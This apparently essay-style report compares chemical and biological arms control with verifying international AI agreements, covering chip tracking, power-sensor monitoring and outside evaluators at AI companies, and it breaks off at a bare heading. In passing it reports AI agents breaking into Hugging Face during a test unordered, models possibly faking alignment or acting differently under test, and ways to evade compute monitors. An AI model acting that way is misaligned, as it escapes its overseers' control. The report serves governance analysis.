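Italy joined the Protocol in 1928, and in December 1935 its aircraft began dropping mustard gas on Ethiopia. Mustard gas is an oily liquid that burns the skin, eyes and lungs. Ethiopia had joined the Protocol that autumn. It had no gas to use in return, and most of its soldiers had no masks. Italy denied some of the attacks and excused others as reprisals for Ethiopian atrocities. The League of Nations already had sanctions in force against Italy, and its members did not add to them in response to the gas. Emperor Haile Selassie described the attacks to the League's Assembly on 30 June 1936, and members lifted the sanctions about two weeks later. The Italian government did not officially admit using gas until 1996.

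In the Second World War, the armies in Europe had far more gas than in 1918 but almost never used it in battle. The Nazi government did, however, use gas to murder enormous numbers of people in its camps. Germany had also invented nerve agents, which can stop a person breathing within minutes, and had made about 12,000 tonnes of one called tabun.

The simplest explanation for this restraint is fear of retaliation. In May 1942 Winston Churchill warned that Britain would gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union. German experts also wrongly believed that the Allies had nerve agents. Japan's conduct supports this explanation. Japan had signed the Protocol but not ratified it. Its army used gas many times in China, which could not retaliate with gas, but hardly ever against American forces, which could.

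Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) gives more weight to the idea that gas had become illegitimate in a way other cruel weapons had not. But the taboo was not strong everywhere. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to study a gas attack on Germany and scorned moral objections, but the chiefs advised against it on practical grounds.

Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) instead attributes the restraint on gas to military habit. Legro compared gas with the bombing of cities and submarine attacks on merchant ships. Governments had tried to restrain all three before the war, and the victims could retaliate against all three, but only the restraint on gas lasted, so fear of retaliation is unlikely to be the whole reason. Legro argues that most armies disliked gas because it depended on the weather and slowed their own advance, and that they had never seriously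 planned to use it first. The Protocol may have helped indirectly, by giving officers who already disliked gas a reason not to prepare for it.

Iraq, a party to the Geneva Protocol since 1931, used mustard gas against Iran from 1983 and tabun from 1984. UN investigators confirmed the attacks. The Security Council condemned Iraq by name in 1986 but imposed no penalty, partly because several powerful governments did not want Iran to win the war. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing between 3,000 and 5,000 people. Lawyers could dispute whether the Protocol applied to that attack, since it covered war between its parties and the victims were Iraq's own citizens.

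Foreign companies had sold Iraq much of the equipment and ingredients, often legally, because no treaty prohibited possessing chemical weapons. Iran responded by starting its own chemical programme. Some of those responsible were tried, but very late. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted Frans van Anraat, who had supplied ingredients, and in 2010 Iraq hanged the general behind the Halabja attack. The arsenal survived until Iraq's defeat in 1991, when a special UN commission began overseeing its destruction, as the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Institutions and tools relevant for compliance and enforcement* recounts.

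### What the 1993 Convention added

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force on 29 April 1997. Members may never develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have. They may not attach reservations to its articles, so no member may keep chemical weapons for retaliation. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, employs the convention's inspectors.

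Many toxic chemicals also have peaceful uses, so the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon mainly by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner has it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and in an amount that fits that purpose. Inspectors use three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to decide where to concentrate.

| Group | Example | Peaceful use | Main control |
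|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Almost none | A country may have at most one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Declaration and inspection above set amounts, and no trade with non-members |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics | Declaration of plants making more than 30 tonnes a year |
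| Unlisted | Chlorine | Water treatment | Legal unless somebody means to use it as a weapon |

Governments declare their relevant factories, and inspectors visit some of them. The inspectors compare a plant's records with its equipment, and can take samples to check that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical there. In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (November 2026), the UK government welcomed the 2027 budget's return to 241 industry inspections a year. But the funding is less certain. According to TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026), members had failed to pay about €20 million, a quarter of the 2026 budget, and the director-general asked all divisions to pause operational work from 1 December.

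Destroying the old stocks has been the Convention's greatest success. Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, of which Russia had about 40,000 and the United States about 28,000. Inspectors stayed at the destruction plants while they were running and checked that what went in matched what the country had declared. The Convention set a deadline of 2007 and allowed extensions to 2012 at the latest, but Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats* notes that the last declared stockpile in the world was then gone.

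Other members did not punish either country for the delay. Several helped pay for the Russian plants, in line with the managerial view.

But inspectors can confirm the destruction only of weapons they know about. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons, somebody used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent first made in the Soviet Union, against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain holds Russia responsible, which Russia denies. The UK statement calls Russia the gravest threat to the Convention and also accuses its army of using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine, where the Convention bans them as a method of warfare, although it allows police to use them.

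### The inspection that nobody has requested

A member that suspects another can start by asking it for an explanation under Article IX of the Convention, either directly or through the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council. The country then has ten days to answer. In June 2025 Mauritania used this article to ask the Council to examine other members' reports of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war (*Note Verbale*, 2025).

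Under the same article, any member can request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country. The accused country cannot refuse, and the Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters vote (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). However, the accused country gets at least 12 hours' notice and can then keep the inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours while they watch the exits. It can also cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which rooms they see. That delay of about five days may be long enough to clean up a small laboratory, though probably not to hide a factory.

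No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. In the Convention's first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never asked for an inspection. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed suspected chemical sites in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) takes up a question from Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross, who asked why the Americans did not send inspectors if they knew enough about these sites to bomb them. Part of the reason is that a special decision in 2013 already let members direct the OPCW to suspected sites in Syria, so a formal challenge would have added less there than elsewhere.

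A country may also hold back for more general reasons. The accuser may have to reveal a spy or a satellite's abilities to show that its suspicion is serious. If inspectors arrive too late and find nothing, the accused can claim that they have cleared its name. The accused may also demand a search of the accuser's own factories. And a powerful country can impose sanctions by itself, without persuading anyone in The Hague.

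In a current example, the United States announced in April 2025 that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons the year before, and imposed sanctions. Sudan denied the allegation and complained that Washington had not gone through the OPCW, according to Arms Control Today's *Sudan Army Said to Use Chlorine as Weapon*. A Sudanese government committee then found no evidence for the allegations. Flatoff (2026), in *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*, reports that the American ambassador rejected this inquiry as no substitute for independent verification, and that Sudan said Washington had ignored its invitation to send experts.

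The OPCW cannot settle the matter on its own initiative. Its then director-general told the Council in October 2025 that the staff "cannot initiate any investigation" (OPCW, 2025). By September 2026 several members had formally asked Sudan for clarification (The National, *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry*, 2026), but in November Britain was still calling on Sudan to investigate itself.

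The right to demand an inspection may have deterred some cheating that nobody will ever know about. That argument gets weaker with time, because a government considering a secret programme can see that no member has used the right in nearly thirty years.

### Syria under the Convention

Syria had belonged to the Geneva Protocol since 1968 but had stayed out of the Convention. In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people. The United States threatened air strikes, which Syria avoided by agreeing, under American and Russian pressure, to join the Convention and hand over its chemical weapons (The National, *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026).

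Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships took them away in 2014, during the civil war, and other countries destroyed them, some on board an American ship in the Mediterranean. Inspectors also confirmed the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared. Syria may have kept other weapons, but it no longer had these chemicals or facilities.

The attacks in Syria continued. Government forces dropped chlorine, which any country can buy to treat water, and in 2017 they used sarin again. An OPCW fact-finding team investigated 74 alleged attacks and confirmed 20, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, but its mandate did not allow it to name the attacker. A joint UN-OPCW team, which was allowed to do so from 2015, blamed the government for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two before a Russian veto ended its work in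 2017.

Members then got around the veto in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to give the OPCW its own team for identifying attackers in Syria. By January 2026 the team had named those responsible in seven cases, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. Russia still disputes the findings against the former government.

In July 2020 the OPCW's Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and sites involved in the 2017 attacks and to settle all the open questions about its original declaration. Syria did neither. In April 2021 members voted to suspend Syria's voting rights, along with other rights, the first time they had done this to any member. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW votes suspend Syria’s rights* reported a vote of 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls the penalty largely symbolic. That seems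 fair, since losing a vote was unlikely to matter much to a government that was bombing its own cities.

National courts did slightly more. In 2019 a Belgian court convicted three companies of exporting chemicals to Syria without the required licences. In 2023 French judges issued an arrest warrant for President Bashar al-Assad over the Ghouta attack. France's highest court cancelled it in July 2025 because he was still head of state when it was issued, and judges issued a new one soon afterwards. By then rebels had overthrown him and he was living in Russia, where the French judges could not have him arrested.

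The new government let the inspectors back in. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that they had reason to suspect more than 100 sites beyond the 26 that Assad's officials had declared. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that some of the bombs matched those dropped in the 2017 attacks. The new openness has limits, since 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from one site after Syria reported them.

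In July 2026 the Council restored Syria's rights, although 19 of 26 questions about its declaration were still open. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete every measure first, but the members had since allowed the Council to restore the rights based on progress. In August inspectors confirmed the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions Syria had destroyed under supervision since 2014. The authorities have detained 18 suspects and say they are preparing a first trial.

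### Which step changed Syria's behaviour?

| Step | What followed |
|---|---|
| Threat of air strikes, 2013 | Syria joined the Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes |
| Questions from inspectors, from 2014 | Syria answered some but kept part of the programme hidden |
| American missile strike, April 2017 | Further attacks, including one that killed about 40 people in Douma a year later |
| American, British and French strikes, April 2018 | Far fewer reported attacks |
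| Loss of voting rights, 2021 | Syria completed none of the required measures |
| Fall of the government, December 2024 | Inspectors reached hidden sites and found weapons |

The threat of force in 2013 had the clearest effect on the old government. It worked partly because the Convention and its inspectors already existed, so Assad had specific terms to accept and others could check that he kept them. Force without that option might have destroyed some chemicals and scattered others. The threat also did more to remove large stocks, which outsiders could count and ship away, than to deter the government from using gas.

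The decline after the 2018 strikes is harder to explain. These strikes were larger than the one in 2017 and may have frightened Assad. But his forces had also retaken most of the areas around Damascus by then, so they had less use for gas. The attacks may not have stopped, either. Syria's new envoy to the OPCW dates the most recent documented incident to 5 December 2024, three days before Assad fell, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Pledges Full Cooperation With OPCW*.

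The inspectors did not stop the attacks, but they prevented Syria from closing the case. They kept a list of discrepancies for over a decade, so they knew where to look when a cooperative government took power.

### A ban on possession with no inspectors

Inspectors in Syria faced a government that lied to them, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors at all. The treaty, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or keeping biological weapons. Members are meant to report to one another each year on matters such as their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but many don't, and nobody checks the reports that are sent. The treaty's support office has five core staff and mostly does administrative work.

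The Soviet Union helped negotiate this ban and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Biopreparat, the programme's main organisation, employed more than 50,000 people and produced anthrax and smallpox, some of it for intercontinental missiles, according to Wasil and colleagues. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and American officials suspected the truth but had no right to visit. Outsiders learned the scale of the programme only from scientists who defected, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989.

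Governments negotiated for years over a supplementary agreement with declarations and visits, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that a cheat could still hide work at undeclared sites, and that visits would expose American companies' secrets. These objections are close to the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

Wasil and colleagues compared five arrangements for controlling technology with both civilian and military uses, including the nuclear, chemical and biological ones. They conclude that the lack of verification undermined the Biological Weapons Convention and that an AI agreement would need strong inspection powers. The first conclusion is persuasive, because even a limited right to visit Sverdlovsk would have made it much harder for the Soviet Union to blame the anthrax outbreak there on bad meat. But five case studies cannot show how much inspection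 would have achieved. Biologists can grow a dangerous stock from a small sample, so there may be little for inspectors to find. Wasil and colleagues also say the OPCW's power to carry out challenge inspections has been crucial to its effectiveness, which is hard to believe because nobody has used that power.

### Use or possession of a dangerous AI capability

Governments negotiating an AI agreement would likewise have to choose between forbidding anyone to use a model for mass harm and restricting who may have a model capable of it. Hacking and making biological weapons are already crimes in most countries, so a ban on use would change little for individuals. Governments could still promise not to attack one another with AI.

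The history of gas is a reason to want more than a ban on use. Restraint mostly held between armies that could retaliate, but not against Ethiopians, Chinese, Iranians and Kurds, who had little or no gas to use in return. A hospital or a small country facing an AI attack would also be unable to threaten retaliation. A ban on use assumes, too, that somebody decides to use the weapon. That is true of a gas shell, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test without anyone at the company ordering an attack.

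However, possession is harder to define for an AI model than for sarin. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so a company could break a strict ban by accident. A model's ability to find flaws in software also helps defenders repair them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whether a chemical with both harmful and legitimate uses is banned depends on its purpose, which often leaves physical signs. Gareth Williams, a former senior OPCW official, told The National that footage from Sudan appeared to show gas canisters adapted as munitions, and that making these would be a breach even if nobody had used one. An AI model may need no such adaptation, so inspectors would have to judge its owner's purpose from other evidence, such as who has access to the model and whether they can turn off its safety filters.

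The rule for Schedule 1 chemicals is probably the closest fit. It lets a country keep a small amount of the most dangerous agents for research and protection if it declares them and accepts inspection. A similar rule for AI would let a developer keep a model above a capability threshold if it reported the model, contained it and controlled who could use it. The Finnish-Norwegian Call, which uses capability thresholds, is compatible with this approach.

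These conditions would have to apply before a developer published the model. Once copies are public, nobody can collect and destroy them all, as other countries did with Syria's 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. Governments would then have to rely mainly on a ban on use.

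## What can inspectors check before an AI system does harm?

A rule about who may keep a dangerous model is useful only if outsiders can check compliance before anyone publishes the model. How much they can check depends on what the developer has promised. Inspectors can already count chips, but they can't yet prove what a rival's data centre did with its chips, and nobody knows how to prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

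The table lists the main promises an AI agreement might contain, ordered roughly by how much help inspectors would need from the developer to check them, least first.

| Promise about | Evidence | What could stay hidden | State of the methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Sales records, site visits, satellite images | Small or disguised sites | Mostly usable now |
| Size of training runs | Job records, re-run samples, power measurements | Runs disguised as other work or split between sites | Trials on single chips |
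| Security and containment | Attempted break-ins, checks of network connections | Weaknesses the testers don't find | Usable if the developer cooperates |
| Tests and their results | Repeat tests on the same model | Abilities the tests don't reveal | Usable if the developer cooperates |
| Internal use | Interviews, company data, access to unreleased models | Whatever the company withholds | Early trials at a few companies |
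| What released models are doing | Records of data entering and leaving data centres | Copies running elsewhere | Mostly designs on paper |

### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory, count it again at the data centre and install cameras there. This needs no new technology, but governments would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

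A less intrusive method would check each chip's location by having it answer signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 km of the server. But anyone who extracted the secret key that identifies the chip could have a device somewhere else answer in its place.

Chips that developers already own are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from Epoch AI, a research group that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. Epoch had located the buildings for just 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify many of the remaining owners, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

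Satellites can spot large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. These results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could hide data centres with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

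A hidden site with 10,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than ten months if each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for recent hardware. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above that size. Several small sites can also share one training run over a network, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

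### What were the chips doing?

Inspectors who have found a data centre still don't know whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of evidence that could help. In principle, any one layer would be enough if governments built it fully, but if they used several, a cheat would have to defeat them all. The proposal covers only operations that use thousands of chips for months.

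Three layers of verification are technical. Security features inside chips could log what each one runs. Devices on network cables could copy the data that chips send each other. Sensors could measure outward signs such as power use, while inspectors re-run samples of the declared work to see whether the results match. The other layers rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

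Governments could start interviewing staff and protecting whistleblowers with little preparation, but nobody knows how well this would work against a small, loyal team. Technical checks could be much more thorough, but Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to get around them until researchers solve a long list of problems.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware methods on a scale from deployable to speculative. Inspectors could already use cloud companies' billing records, which show who rented how many chips and for how long. The methods that a treaty between rivals would need most are the least developed. For example, a trustworthy counter of the operations each chip performs still needs research. Nvidia's H100 chip has counters, but engineers designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure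 version would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to spread widely.

Estimates like these can be optimistic. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably take engineers less than two years to design and test a sealed monitoring processor that sits beside existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari still classed such devices as ideas without a working prototype.

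Research on power sensors has made more progress. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of the chip training models, running finished models and doing unrelated work. Their software distinguished the three with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Training is recognizable mainly because the chip regularly pauses to update the model, which briefly lowers its power use.

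Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to disguise training as ordinary use of a finished model. The software caught three of their four disguises at least 99 percent of the time. It caught the fourth, which mixed small updates to a model with long stretches of ordinary use, only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule that checked for the drop in power raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a cheat would need more time and chips.

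Inspectors can't anticipate every way of hiding prohibited work, so Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested software that learned only what permitted work looked like and flagged everything else. In a trial on one chip, it detected all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Seven months earlier, Ansari had noted that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use.

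The monitor's weak point is the recording of permitted work that inspectors use for comparison. An operator who controls the chips while inspectors make this recording could add training to it. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm level, the monitor missed one form of hidden training completely and raised no false alarms that might have warned inspectors of a problem.

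Power use is much weaker evidence of how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy that an older chip, the Nvidia A100, uses for each operation. In the number format they treated as the declared one, an operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers the chip was multiplying. Inspectors have to allow for the higher figure, so an operator can do the declared work at the lower one and use the difference for hidden operations, which take as little as 0.51 picojoules each. Each declared operation can leave enough spare energy for about two hidden ones.

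The chip also needs spare time for the hidden work, so the most dangerous case is a chip whose declared work fills about 42 percent of its capacity. Inspectors with only a power meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of that chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because the hidden work may use a faster number format. The 116 percent is an upper limit, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 41 percent. With extra conditions, such as letting inspectors re-run the declared work at the same chip settings, they lowered the limit to 5.9 percent.

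### A data centre under suspicion

Suppose an agreement requires developers to report every training run above 10²⁶ operations. A company declares a data centre with 50,000 chips and says that for the past 90 days it has used them only to serve customers. A foreign government, perhaps after a tip from an employee, says the company secretly trained a model there.

The inspectors begin with the declaration. They count the chips, compare the total with sales records and calculate how much computing the site could have done. Running continuously for 90 days, 50,000 chips provide 108 million chip-hours. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations a second, the alleged run would take about 70 million chip-hours, so the site could have completed it in that time.

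They then turn to what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting". The company hands over a register of everything its chips did. The inspectors pick jobs from it, re-run parts of them in a secure data centre that both sides trust, and check that the results match. They don't have to find the secret run. They only have to confirm enough honest work that too few hours remain for it:

unexplained hours = total hours − confirmed hours

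| Confirmed | Unexplained | If the limit is 10²⁶ (70 million hours) | If the limit is 10²⁵ (7 million hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 78 million | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 60 million | 48 million | No such run at this site | Inconclusive |
| 105 million | 3 million | No such run at this site | No such run at this site |

The lower limit matters because training keeps getting more efficient, so a limit that restrains developers today may have to fall to a tenth of its current level. Inspectors would then have to confirm about 94 percent of the site's hours instead of a little over a third. Even a clear result covers only one site, since 48 million unexplained hours could be part of a run shared with other data centres.

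Now suppose the inspectors can confirm only 30 million hours, because much of the work involves customers' confidential data and some records are missing. This doesn't show that the company is guilty. Electricity records might help. At their theoretical maximum of about 1,000 trillion operations a second, the chips could have done 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the A100 results applied here, the company could have hidden 41 percent of that, or 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, which is more than enough for the alleged run. If the inspectors could reduce the share that could be hidden to 5.9 percent, the company could have hidden only 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and it would be cleared of breaking the higher limit.

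The inspectors could also reach a clear finding against the company. If sensors had been in place from the start, they might show weeks of training on thousands of chips at once, with no matching job in the register. Sensors installed after the accusation would miss any earlier training, so the inspectors would depend on interviews and on finding files from the secret model, which the company would have had time to delete or move.

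Baker and colleagues point out that a treaty can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. This would deal with a company that refuses to let inspectors in, but it would help less with one that cooperates and says it has lost the records. They also note that the secure data centre for re-running jobs still has to be built.

### What can tests show?

Inspectors have to test a model to find out whether it is dangerous, because even a complete record of its training run would not show this. They first have to make sure they have the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a sealed computing environment that accepts only software both sides have approved. This would prevent the inspectors from copying the model and the developer from substituting a less dangerous one. Comparing the model files later would show whether the developer released the model that the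 inspectors tested. However, current chips may not be secure enough to keep a determined government from interfering with this environment.

An agreement can require particular tests, and inspectors can check that the developer ran them and reported the scores honestly, but the results are harder to interpret. A model that completes a dangerous task for the testers clearly has the ability. Failure is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way or the model may behave differently during tests. Anthropic says outside evaluators need the expertise to notice when an evaluation is failing, for instance because a model is pretending to share its developer's aims, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

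Checking what a model does after release requires knowing where every copy is. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the model's files locked inside a few secure data centres and monitoring those closely. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a monitoring device for the cable that connects a group of AI computers to the outside world. It would record a digital fingerprint of all the data passing through, which inspectors could later compare with the operator's account. So far the device is only a design, and it couldn't monitor undeclared computers, including those of people who have downloaded a published model.

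### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The closest thing to international inspectors inside an AI company is a set of voluntary arrangements from autumn 2026. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can remove information in a few narrow categories. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

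Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons risks, needs the company's approval to publish. Infobae reports that Anthropic compared its scheme with the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. The comparison slightly flatters Anthropic because banks, unlike Anthropic, don't choose their examiners.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and many safety researchers thought the agreements fell well short of that. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for Apollo, which will have six people at the company for four months. They will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone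 would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

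Evaluators need time as well as access. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had only six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, and one investigator said the agents' answers were often wrong or left out key details. An international inspectorate would have just as many records to read and would have to be careful about using a company's own models to read them.

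Short projects can work well when the task is narrow. METR lists an exercise from October in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. They found a number of new weaknesses, as a METR employee had done at Anthropic in March. Inspectors could check a promise about security or containment in much the same way. A failed attack would be only moderately reassuring, because a better attacker might still get through. And inspectors who do get through can't publish all the details without helping real attackers.

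Internal use is the hardest stage to judge from outside. In a separate project, METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and learned things that testing the models on sale could not have shown. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to Anthropic's own use of AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic had not released the models responsible. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also found that the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration.

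But the public can't check METR's reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made the work harder to check, in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. His concern is reasonable, and it is an AI version of the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. The concern would be more serious if the inspectors answered to a group of governments that included the company's foreign rivals.

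METR has tried reviewing companies at regular intervals instead of waiting for them to release new products. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company gave access to its most capable internal models and described how it used and monitored AI. Regular reviews seem a better basis for an agreement than tests at release, because a company may never release its most dangerous model. However, the companies took part voluntarily and approved which private information METR could disclose.

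### Who would send the inspectors?

An international body would need inspectors and a right to enter without an invitation. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, using a database at Uppsala University. Countries in two-party treaties almost always inspect each other. For example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Treaties with many members used an organisation's inspectors 47 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for two-party treaties. These organisations also relied on remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as much.

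Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new AI organisation that combines these methods. It would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports and cloud use, send inspectors to look into anything odd, and routinely visit the largest sites. An unexplained jump in computing could trigger an inspection automatically, without one government having to accuse another. This is sensible, because members of the chemical weapons treaty have never used their right to demand a challenge inspection. Inspectors would still need the host government to let them in, but that government would find it harder to dismiss the visit as a rival's political attack.

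Recruiting qualified inspectors would be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international arms inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspection procedures would also need constant revision because AI changes every 6 to 24 months, whereas chemical weapons inspectors still mostly use rules from 1997.

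Countries without frontier developers could supply some of the inspectors. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* suggests Australia because it has no leading company to protect and no frontier programme that could use a rival's secrets. It concedes that China would not see Australia, an American ally, as neutral. More practically, it proposes that Australia let researchers test monitoring equipment in working data centres, with the operators' consent. The power sensor trials each used a single chip, so researchers still need to find out whether the results hold for thousands of chips working together.

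Inspectors would also need a way to combine weak evidence from many sources. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how the nuclear agency does this when it evaluates a whole country about once a year. Analysts compare what the government reports with what inspectors find and with other information, such as news, trade data and scientific papers. Krawec considers AI equivalents for 24 of the agency's tools, and rates a shared database of public information about AI developers as highly feasible because researchers could build one without anyone's permission. Voluntary company reports get a medium rating, and compulsory lists of the hardware in each data centre get a low one. Counting hardware is technically among the easiest jobs in this field, but no organisation currently has the authority to demand the lists.

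The automatic triggers would also need to raise very few false alarms. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on one chip. A single alarm is too little to calculate a reliable rate, but if it were typical, a data centre with 50,000 chips would produce about 136,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when thousands of chips raised them together, as would happen in a large training run. Governments would have to agree on the threshold. A government that planned to cheat would argue for a high one, and an honest government might do the same to avoid weekly inspections.

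## Can punishment after the fact deter harmful AI deployments?

Governments that relied on penalties could avoid arguing over alarm thresholds. They would let companies build and run the models they wanted, and penalize them when a model hurt somebody. Nobody would have to forecast which models are dangerous, which is a considerable advantage when inspectors can learn so little from a failed test. Companies whose models do no harm would need no permits or inspections. The courts and many of the necessary laws already exist.

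The main benefit of punishment should be the harm it deters. As Shavell argued, a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to use what it knows about the risk. That may include hazards no official has thought of, which rules written in advance would miss.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

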